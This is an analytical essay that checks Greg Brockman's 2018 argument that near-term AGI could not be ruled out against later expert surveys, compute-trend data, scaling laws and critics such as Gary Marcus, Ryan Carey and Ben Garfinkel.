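# Greg Brockman's 2018 talk "Can we rule out near-term AGI?" checked against later progress

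## What Brockman argued in 2018

Greg Brockman gave the talk "Can we rule out near-term AGI?" in 2018, when he was chief technology officer of OpenAI, the artificial intelligence laboratory he had co-founded. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman argued that nobody could confidently rule out such systems in the near term. He based this on the history of neural networks, the fast growth of the computing power behind them, and results such as OpenAI's bots for the video game Dota 2. The talk is harder to score than an ordinary forecast because he did not predict that AGI would come soon. In the same months, however, he made several definite predictions about the coming years.

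Brockman was chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe before he started OpenAI in December 2015 with Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others. In 2018 OpenAI was still a San Francisco nonprofit, with separate arms for capabilities research, safety and policy. In an April 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled that about two years earlier OpenAI had begun to realise that building AGI would take "many billions of dollars", more than a nonprofit could raise. OpenAI therefore had a stake in whether people took near-term AGI seriously, because the case for doing so also supported its plans for raising money.

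### What survives of the talk

Brockman most probably gave the talk at Web Summit, a large technology conference, in Lisbon in November 2018. No transcript has surfaced, so the only known written record is the published abstract, which does not define "near-term". This section therefore takes the steps of his argument from what he and OpenAI said elsewhere around that time, which was much the same on each occasion.

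The closest match to the talk's wording is Brockman's testimony to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives on 26 June 2018. His written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, contains most of the numbers and explains why AGI might come sooner than people expected. The official hearing record, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), adds his spoken statement and his answers to questions. In the record, he comes very close to the talk's title when he says that, given the progress so far, "we can't confidently rule it out".

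In *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*, the abstract of a September keynote, Brockman (2018) attributed OpenAI's recent results to "simple ideas coupled with large amounts of computation". On 9 November, Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, gave a closely related talk at the AI Frontiers Conference. According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder*, he concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". O'Reilly's learning platform has a full recording of Brockman's keynote.

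The Fridman interview has the fullest version of the history, but speech-recognition software produced the transcript (Isaac Asimov appears as "Asa Geismov"), so its exact wording may be wrong. The interview also took place after OpenAI had built GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent prose. Brockman's comments there on language models are therefore evidence of his views in 2019, but only weak evidence of what he told an audience in 2018.

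### Neural networks and training compute

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. A computer sets the weights through training. It runs the network on an example, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers of units.

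In image recognition, the examples are correctly labeled pictures. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to reward, so it doesn't need correct answers to copy. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning that suits games, the system plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

Brockman told Congress that all AI systems rest on algorithms, data and compute. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and one operation on decimal numbers is called a FLOP. OpenAI counted in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

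### The "AI and Compute" analysis

The central piece of evidence was an analysis called "AI and Compute", which OpenAI published in May 2018. Its researchers estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems from 2012 onwards, in two ways. One was to work from the hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Sutskever and two colleagues built in 2012, trained for between five and six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips rarely run at their peak, so OpenAI assumed about a third of it:

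2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 1/3 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

That is about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The other method was to count the operations directly. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, at 0.75 billion add-multiplies per image. Each add-multiply is two operations, and a further factor of three covers the forward pass and the backward pass that adjusts the weights. This gave OpenAI 0.0054 petaflop/s-days (the rounded factors multiply out to 0.0056), so the two methods agree closely. For the whole set of systems, OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three. That is enough here, because an error of a factor of three at one end of the trend would move the doubling time by about a third of a month.

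AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google's DeepMind laboratory presented in 2017, was at the other end. It used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which implies about 1,700 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI put the doubling time at 3.5 months and later corrected it to 3.4. Either way, compute was growing roughly tenfold a year. Under Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for computer hardware, with a doubling every 18 months, it would have grown about twelvefold over the entire period. Brockman spoke of six years in his testimony, but a 300,000-fold rise at 3.5 months a doubling takes a little over five. When OpenAI's researchers added older systems, back to 1959, they found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012 and much faster only after that.

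Faster chips explain only part of this. Most of the growth came because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and their employers were willing to pay for them. OpenAI estimated that the largest training runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so there was plenty of room to spend more. Cost would eventually stop the trend, and physics would limit the chips, but OpenAI thought it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term. Brockman made the same kind of argument about AGI itself in the talk.

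OpenAI also listed important work that had needed very little compute. The list included *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and its successors. Training its model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero. The paper contributed mostly a new network design, a kind of progress that a chart of compute in the largest training runs doesn't measure.

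### The argument, step by step

Brockman did not number his premises in any of these places. Put in order, they come to this:

1. Researchers gave up on neural networks too soon, at a time when computers were too small to show what the method could do.
2. One simple method now works across many tasks, beats the older methods on them, and improves with scale.
3. The compute behind the largest training runs is growing about tenfold a year, and it can keep growing fast for several more years on proven hardware technology.
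4. Therefore confidence that AGI is far off is unwarranted.

The first premise is historical. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brockman began with the perceptron, a neural network of the late 1950s. Newspapers reported that it would one day recognise people and translate speech. It could do neither, and Brockman said critics spent ten years discrediting this line of research until the funding dried up. Interest returned in the 1980s. Brockman credited larger and more widely available computers rather than the usual explanation, backpropagation, an algorithm for working out how each weight should change. Even then, people were running networks of only 20 or so neurons. Neural networks, an idea from the 1940s and 1950s, did not become the best way of solving practical problems until 2012. By then the field had gone through two "winters" of collapsed hopes, and talk of AGI had become almost taboo.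 He thought researchers "took the wrong lesson from AI history".

Brockman called the properties in the second premise generality, competence and scalability. In his written testimony, he supported the first two with a list of results. Accuracy on a standard image-recognition test had risen from 75% in 2011, before neural networks became dominant, to around 98% in 2017, compared with about 95% for humans. The test is forgiving, since an answer counts if the right label is among five guesses. Google Translate had improved markedly in 2016 by switching to neural networks. Speech recognition had gone from barely working to running on phones. In games, the systems had moved from 1970s Atari games in 2013 to Go in 2015 and Dota 2 in 2017 and 2018. Computer-generated faces were still low-resolution in 2014, but by 2017 people found them hard to tell from real ones. Sutskever's list that November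 was similar.

Brockman's best example of scalability was Dota 2. OpenAI took a known reinforcement-learning algorithm and ran it at about a thousand times the scale its inventor had tested, and the bots planned further ahead than the inventor had thought possible. Brockman thought there was still much room to scale up. He told Congress that the networks of 2018 usually had about as many artificial neurons as an insect has biological ones, but warned that the two numbers are not directly comparable.

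Brockman wrote that, to solve harder problems, OpenAI had ended up building systems that were more general because they learned more for themselves and relied less on knowledge supplied by people. On this view, these results are progress towards AGI, which lies further in the direction the field is already moving. If general intelligence instead needs something different in kind, successes on separate tasks are much weaker evidence of how near it is. The psychologist Gary Marcus was already making this kind of objection, as Synced noted in its report of Sutskever's talk.

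Brockman's fourth step contrasted with the views of others at the hearing. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the session, opened by calling AGI decades away. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's research and audit agency, testified that general AI was unlikely to be "fully achieved for decades if at all". Asked why he saw it differently, Brockman said that too much of the debate ran on emotion and intuition, and he pointed to the compute figures. He added that the growth in compute "doesn't mean that it's going to happen soon", only that nobody could exclude it, and that "we're in a fog" for as long as the hardware kept growing like this.

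In the written version, Brockman also said it was "unwise to be too confident in either direction" before more evidence came in. He left open whether the coming compute and near-term improvements in algorithms would be enough for AGI, or whether it would require a future breakthrough. By 2019 he was saying that scaling up existing systems would not be enough. "There are missing ideas", he told Fridman, and the one he named was reasoning. A person can get a better answer to a harder question by thinking longer, whereas GPT-2 did no extra processing for hard questions. He suggested that a model could perhaps generate a whole sequence of thoughts and keep only the last part. He did not know whether fixing the problem would take a small tweak or many ideas and decades of work.

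His definition of AGI also sets a high bar. His examples of economically valuable work included starting companies, making business deals, writing books and cleaning up disaster sites, so a system that only handles text would struggle to qualify. The closest his testimony came to a timeline was his expectation that compute would keep growing for five years. In the interview he gave a wide range, saying AGI would come "certainly within our lifetimes" and possibly much sooner than people would expect.

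### Expectations that can be checked

Brockman wanted measurement from Congress so that people could plan using forecasts instead of intuitions. His testimony includes several expectations that later events could confirm or refute.

- **The compute trend continues.** This is the boldest of them in the form he gave it aloud, in the record of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology: the 3.5-month doubling would go on for another five years. He compared the growth since 2012 to a phone battery that lasts 800 years instead of a day, and the next five years to one that lasts 100 million years. That is a further 125,000-fold rise. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, it would put the largest training run of mid-2023 at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.
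- **Compute grows substantially every year for at least five years.** This is the weaker form, from the written testimony, with no rate attached. It could hold even if the doubling time became much longer.
- **Breakthroughs keep pace or accelerate.** He expected this as new computers reached the market and researchers learned to use many of them together. He did not say how to count a breakthrough.
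- **Data and compute matter less as bottlenecks.** Systems could learn from unlabelled text, as OpenAI's first GPT model had from 7,000 books, or spend compute to generate their own data in simulation.
- **New chip companies help.** OpenAI was tracking more than 45 hardware startups, most of them American and most building on proven technology.
- **AI moves on to very hard, valuable real-world tasks.** Brockman called this the next step after the systems of 2018 and placed it short of AGI, without a date. His examples were devising and performing experiments in chemistry or neuroscience; helping to design drugs, cars, software, hardware and infrastructure; performing surgery more precisely and safely than human surgeons; and directing thousands of self-driving cars and drones across a city or a rural area.

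## Does the argument support its conclusion?

To say that nobody can rule out near-term AGI might mean that it is merely possible, that it is likely enough to be worth preparing for, or that it is more likely than not. Brockman's premises support these three claims to very different degrees.

### Possible, worth preparing for, or likely

The premises support the claim that near-term AGI was possible, but the claim is so weak that almost any premises would. No outcome can refute it. If 2023 passed without AGI, AGI by 2023 might still have been possible in 2018, just as a losing lottery ticket could have won. Refuting the claim would take a proof that nobody could build AGI in time, and nobody knows how to prove that about a technology that doesn't exist yet. A listener who already put the chance at one in a thousand could agree with Brockman without changing that estimate.

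Brockman seems to have meant that AGI was worth preparing for, since he wanted Congress to measure progress so that people could plan. Whether it was depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If preparing costs C and would avert a loss of L, it is worthwhile when the probability is above C/L. Synced's report on Sutskever's talk included a quote from the philosopher Vincent Müller, who thought that with stakes this high, a chance of "say, 3%" was enough to motivate safety research. That holds if the research costs less than 3% of the loss it would avert.

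Brockman's premises don't establish a 3% chance of near-term AGI, or any other specific probability, but they do weaken the reasons for putting the chance near zero. The early failures of neural networks are weaker evidence against the method if the computers of the time were too small to test it, and the past pace of progress is a poor guide when one of the main inputs is growing tenfold a year. This is enough to justify preparing for AGI if the stakes are as high as Brockman believed, but the argument needs that claim about the stakes as an additional premise.

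To conclude that AGI was likely soon, one would also have to show that scaling up known methods would lead to AGI and that the compute of the next few years would be enough. Brockman left both questions open, and Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel were already raising doubts in 2018 about how much the compute trend implied.

One way to make "rule out" precise is to choose a probability and a date. In her 2020 talk *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Asya Bergal, then at AI Impacts, a group that studies when such systems might arrive, asked whether the chance of human-level AI within 20 years was below 5%. She examined three reasons to think it was: experts disagree with short timelines, compute will run out, and current methods are insufficient. None of them settled the question, and her estimate changed so much as she read that she declined to give one. That supports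 Brockman, but only over 20 years. A 5% chance spread evenly over 20 years leaves about 1.3% for any five-year period.

### Scoring a hedged forecast

A forecast that something probably won't happen can still earn a score, as long as it comes with a number. The usual tool is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Take the forecast "AGI by mid-2023", five years after Brockman's testimony:

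| Probability given | Penalty if AGI had not arrived | Penalty if AGI had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without AGI, the forecaster who said 1% beats the one who said 10% by only 0.0099. If AGI had arrived, that forecaster would have lost by 0.1701, about 17 times as much. Their expected penalties are equal if the true chance was 5.5%, so anyone who thought it was higher would expect a lower penalty from saying 10%. A forecaster who ruled AGI out by saying 0% gets no penalty if it fails to arrive and the maximum penalty, 1, if it arrives.

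If AGI does not arrive by a forecast date, that one outcome is therefore weak evidence of who judged the odds well. Events correctly given a 10% chance still fail to happen nine times out of ten. Scores become informative when they cover many forecasts.

This table has no row for Brockman because he gave no probability. Some listeners may have taken him to mean 2% and others 30%. We can firmly score only his supporting expectations, such as five more years of growth in compute.

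### Had the experts ruled it out?

The best measure of expert opinion available in 2018 was the survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey ran in May and June 2016. It went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) responded. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher bar than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", so a consistent respondent should have considered AGI in OpenAI's sense at least as likely to arrive by any given date.

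Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10% chance within nine years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061). The field therefore appeared not to have ruled out near-term AGI.

But a minority who expect AGI very soon can raise the average probability for early dates. The median answers, in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), are a better guide to what the typical researcher expected. They also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Half the respondents estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence by given dates, and their median answers were 1% within ten years and 10% within 20. The other half estimated when the chance would reach given levels, and their median answers were 15 years for a 10%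 chance and 40 years for a 50% chance.

So the typical expert in 2016 put the chance by 2026 at somewhere between 1% and a little under 10%, and the chance by 2023 must have been lower. If "near-term" means five years, many of them had more or less ruled out AGI by Müller's 3% standard, and Brockman was disagreeing with them. If it means 15 or 20 years, they hadn't, and he was saying nothing unusual. Tim Persons, who told the same hearing that general AI was decades away, was describing the middle of the experts' range, while Brockman was talking about the early end.

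It is doubtful how far we can rely on any of these numbers. When asked first about specific jobs and then about all jobs, respondents gave a median 0.01% chance of full automation within 20 years, against 10% for high-level machine intelligence. Yet machines that can do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues also found that respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Bergal concluded that people probably shouldn't put much weight on such surveys.

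Forecasts based on an easier definition weren't near-term either. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked about machines able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such machines would exist by around 2040 to 2050.

Expert forecasts hardly changed for several years after the talk. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019, with different wording, that gave a 50% chance by 2060. The 2022 round of the original survey also gave a 50% chance by 2060, and a 10% chance by 2029. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers surveyed in autumn 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The date for a 50% chance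 had moved 13 years closer in one year, after moving one year in the previous six. A jump like that suggests that the earlier forecasts were less reliable than they looked, which supports Brockman's warning against confidence, but it doesn't show whether 2047 is right.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a fourth round took place in 2024, but the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts.

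*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts that a different panel made in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, but the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every such occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

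Some specialist forecasters expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The difference in milestones is too small to explain a gap of more than 20 years between the forecasts.

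### The lesson of the perceptron

Brockman's premise that researchers gave up on neural networks too soon rests heavily on the perceptron, which is also one of the field's clearest cases of promising too much. In July 1958 the US Navy showed the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's invention to the press by simulating it on an IBM computer. After about 50 trials, the program could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* and other papers reported the promises about recognising people and translating speech that Brockman later recalled.

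The best-known critique came in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines could not compute. A small example shows the kind of limit involved. Take a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and training can change w₁, w₂ and b. Suppose it should switch on when exactly one input is 1:

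- For the two cases where it should be on, w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Added together, w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0.
- For the two cases where it should be off, b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. Added together, w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0.

These contradict each other, so no weights will work, no matter how long the training or how fast the computer. A second layer of units removes the problem. Minsky and Papert knew this, but they guessed that networks with more layers would be a dead end too, and nobody then had a good algorithm for training them. Small computers were therefore at most part of the reason the first wave failed.

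Backpropagation eventually filled that gap, but the dates give some support to Brockman's view that the revival of the 1980s owed more to computing power. Paul Werbos had described backpropagation for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it took off only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their demonstrations in 1986, when computers were much cheaper. The 20-neuron networks Brockman described don't need a large computer, though. Cheaper machines probably let more people experiment, and backpropagation gave them a method worth trying. Brockman's general view was similar. Asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast what 2019 held for OpenAI, he answered "Massive scale", then corrected himself to "ideas plus scale".

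The critics were right that the perceptron couldn't do what the newspapers promised. But anyone who concluded that neural networks never would was wrong, since phones now use them to recognise faces and translate speech. That took more than half a century, so the enthusiasts were right about what neural networks could eventually do but far too optimistic about when. The episode shows the risk of both dismissing a method too early and believing its promoters about dates.

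Brockman's historical examples are also subject to selection bias. People still talk about the perceptron because neural networks eventually worked. To estimate how often dismissed methods later succeed, we would also have to count the ones that never did, and Brockman offered no such count. Cautious forecasts have sometimes been right, too. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) recounts a 1972 poll at a London lecture series in which most respondents correctly thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. The history is a good reason for wide error bars, but not for an earlier expected date.

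### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, then a psychology professor at New York University, objected more directly, arguing in 2018 that deep learning was unlikely to produce AGI on its own and that researchers should treat it "simply as one tool among many" (quoted by Synced). He said it needed huge amounts of data, coped badly with situations unlike its training, had no natural way to represent hierarchical structure, and could not tell causes from correlations. He wanted researchers to combine it with other methods, including the explicit symbols and rules of older AI.

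That November, Sutskever replied that deep learning had "repeatedly and rapidly broken through 'insurmountable' barriers". That is a fair reason to distrust the next claim of a barrier. It is weaker than it sounds, though, because most of his examples were tasks with plenty of labelled data or a simulator that took little compute, where Marcus's complaints mattered least. Brockman had a better reply in 2019, after GPT-2. The model was trained only on text, yet it wrote about smoke coming from flames. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that many people would have said a system needed a body and real-world experience to get such results. But GPT-2 also wrote about fires burning underwater. Bergal, who considered objections much like Marcus's a year later, thought there wasn't enough evidence to call the methods fundamentally insufficient.

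Brockman and Marcus were closer than they seem. Brockman already counted reasoning among the missing ideas, and he and Sutskever were starting a team to work on it. Asked what result would impress him, he said "Theorem proving". The two men disagreed about how much deep learning lacked and how long it would take to find the missing pieces. Marcus's argument rules out near-term AGI only if those pieces are also slow to find, which doesn't follow from their being missing.

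In 2025 Marcus still argued that large language models would not reach AGI by themselves. He also said companies had begun to prove him right by letting their models run ordinary computer code, which he counted as the kind of hybrid he had recommended. If he is right, developers supplied at least one missing component within about seven years by attaching it to a neural network. That is closer to the small tweak Brockman hoped for than to the decades of work he feared.

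## How training compute grew after 2018

Brockman told Congress that the compute used in the largest training runs would keep doubling every 3.5 months for another five years, but the largest known run of mid-2023 used at most about a thousandth of the compute he had forecast. Growth nearly stopped around the time he spoke, then resumed in 2020 at a slower but still very fast rate.

### Working out the forecast

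OpenAI's figures put AlphaGo Zero at about 1,740 petaflop/s-days in October 2017. At the corrected doubling time of 3.4 months, 20 doublings take 68 months and end in June 2023, five years after the testimony. Twenty doublings multiply the starting figure by 2^20, or about 1.05 million:

1,740 × 1.05 million ≈ 1.8 billion petaflop/s-days ≈ 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP

Brockman's comparison with phone batteries gives the lower target of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because it measures growth from mid-2018, when AlphaGo Zero still held the record for training compute. The lower target is the fairer test of what he said, while the higher one tests OpenAI's trend line.

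GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had the largest known training run as of that June. *Data on AI Models*, published by the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, which estimates how much compute developers use, lists GPT-4 as the first model above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, which used a similar amount of compute, took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it fell short of Brockman's forecast by a factor of 1,000 and of OpenAI's trend line by a factor of 8,000.

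| Training run | Release | Estimated FLOP | FLOP on the 3.4-month trend | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^23 | none |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^25 | 270-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^28 | 4,300-fold |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^31 | 50,000-fold |

The GPT-3 figure comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model. Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, but most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so another model may have used more. Brockman's forecast ended in 2023, and the last row only shows the compute that the old trend would have produced if it had continued.

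Between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4, compute doubled about seven times instead of 19, or once every nine months on average. The first doubling took 31 months, but from GPT-3 to Grok 4 compute doubled about every six months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. If the largest training runs kept growing at that rate from Grok 4, they would reach Brockman's 2023 figure in late 2027 and OpenAI's trend-line figure in early 2029.

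### Why the trend broke

Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added recent large experiments to OpenAI's chart and found that training compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings in the previous three years. Lyzhov estimated that returning to the trend would take a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero gives a gap of more than 2,000-fold, so the estimate, if anything, understated how far compute had fallen behind.

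In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues recalculated the trend with more systems and a longer period. They found a doubling time of 5.7 months for September 2012 to February 2022. When they restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they got 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, so most of the difference came from the later years.

The measured growth rate also depends on which systems are included. Sevilla and colleagues thought that a separate class of very expensive projects had appeared around 2015 to 2017. Within that class, compute doubled every three months up to the end of 2017 and every 8.7 months afterwards. The three-month figure is based on only seven systems. AlphaGo Master, an earlier version of the Go program, used 22 times as much compute as anything before it in their data, and AlphaGo Zero used twice as much again. They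 estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, twice OpenAI's estimate. If so, even GPT-3 didn't beat it, and the record stood for almost four years. Leaving out the two Go programs hardly changes the growth rate for all systems together, but it makes a large difference for the record-setting runs. Brockman was forecasting those runs, and the trend he extended ended at one company's unusually lavish project.

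Some of the earlier growth also came from using more chips, which was easy at first but hard to repeat. OpenAI had noted that most results before 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and that large-scale results over the next two years used 10 to 100. A rich company can easily go from eight chips to several hundred, but multiplying the number by the same factor a few more times requires building data centres.

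For about three years, nobody was willing to spend much more on a training run than AlphaGo Zero had cost, which a 2018 estimate put at roughly $10 million. Lyzhov put GPT-3 at $5 million to $12 million. Spending rose steeply only after that. Epoch AI estimates that training costs now grow 3.5-fold a year, while computing performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Together, these amount to 5.2-fold growth a year, which accounts for nearly all of the growth in training compute, and most of it comes from higher spending. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs, a source of growth that may run out around 2027.

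If Brockman's prediction meant that training compute would keep doubling every 3.5 months, it was therefore wrong by about three orders of magnitude. His written testimony said only that existing technology "allows for" substantial increases each year. This was technically correct, since developers later made such increases on conventional chips, without the quantum or optical breakthroughs he had said they wouldn't need. But they didn't make them in 2018 or 2019, so the statement failed as a yearly forecast. Training compute still grew about 2.5-fold a year on average from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, compared with 1.6-fold under Moore's law.

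### Who would pay for it?

Two weeks after the hearing, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long the trend could remain affordable. Compute was growing tenfold a year, while its price was falling tenfold only every four to 12 years. Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiment would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million, it would reach $20 billion, about the whole annual research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. If the US government were willing to spend 1% of GDP, as it had at the peak of the Manhattan Project, the trend could continue for five to six years, until the cost reached $200 billion. Chips that were 1,000 times cheaper than expected would extend it by another three or four years. Carey called Brockman's five-year forecast "a bold prediction" and put the upper limit for the trend at ten years.

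Scaling up a $10 million training run 125,000-fold would cost $1.25 trillion at 2018 prices. If prices fell at the rates Carey used, a single experiment in 2023 would cost between $70 billion and $480 billion. By comparison, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it ended well before reaching the limits he calculated. Growth stalled when the largest runs still cost around $10 million, because developers were unwilling to spend nearly as much as they could afford. Spending has since reached the range he treated as a ceiling. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that covers serving customers and all its research as well as its largest training run.

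Carey also took seriously the possibility that a few more years of growth would be enough for AGI. He calculated the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, assuming that an AI that learned as efficiently could then do what an 18-year-old can. The median estimate was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10^26 FLOP. On the old trend, the largest training run would have passed that by about the end of 2021. Grok 4 came close to it in 2025. This is weak evidence about how near AGI is, because published estimates of the compute needed for a brain simulation ranged from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, and nobody knew how efficient the learning methods would be. Carey also offered a simpler check, which was that if AGI was further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet, it was more than six years away.

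### Was fast growth bad news?

Ben Garfinkel thought people were drawing the wrong conclusion from the compute data. His *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, revised in February 2019, named Brockman as someone who had used the trend to argue that near-term AGI was plausible. Garfinkel replied that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, each increase had produced less progress than they realised.

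Training compute grew 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Moore's law alone would have produced a 12-fold increase, or about 3.6 doublings, so someone in 2017 who credited the progress to Moore's law would have overestimated the progress from each doubling by a factor of five. The faster growth was also harder to sustain. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, and people to be "underwhelmed" by how far the field had got by then. He pointed out that in other sciences, such as drug development, people usually treat fast-rising research spending as a bad sign.

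He considered defending the optimistic reading by estimating how much compute a human-level system needs, showing that it would be available before growth stopped, and arguing that having it would be nearly enough. He thought it very hard to make all three steps convincing. Without them, the data might suggest an earlier date for AGI if it was coming soon, but shouldn't make anyone much more confident that it was coming soon. I find this the better of the two objections because it applies even if the money never runs out.

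Garfinkel's prediction about compute came true almost immediately, since growth had already stalled when he revised the piece, but developers went on to make much more progress than he expected, with far less compute than Brockman expected. Compute began growing quickly again in 2020, and Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning training.

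### Scaling laws

One reason companies started spending again was that they could now predict what they would get for the money. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When neither model size nor data held a model back, the loss L fell smoothly as training compute C rose:

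L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Because the exponent is so small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, the same million-fold increase that OpenAI's trend implied by 2023. Garfinkel was right that the returns were low, but they were also predictable, so a company could train small models, extend the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. GPT-3 came out four months later.

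The 2020 paper also contained an expensive mistake. It advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted a formula with separate terms for N, the number of adjustable weights, and D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text:

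L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain even with unlimited size and data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, its limited size added 0.05 of avoidable loss and its limited data added 0.25, so it was much too big for its training data. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two models used about the same amount, but Chinchilla's total avoidable loss was 0.25, compared with Gopher's 0.30, and it beat Gopher on most tests. Later researchers refitted the constants and got somewhat different values, but still found that size and data should increase at about the same rate.

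### Getting more from each operation

Chinchilla is an example of a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which means needing less compute to reach the same performance. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet at image recognition took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which meant the requirement had halved every 16 months. Progress in language models has been faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year.

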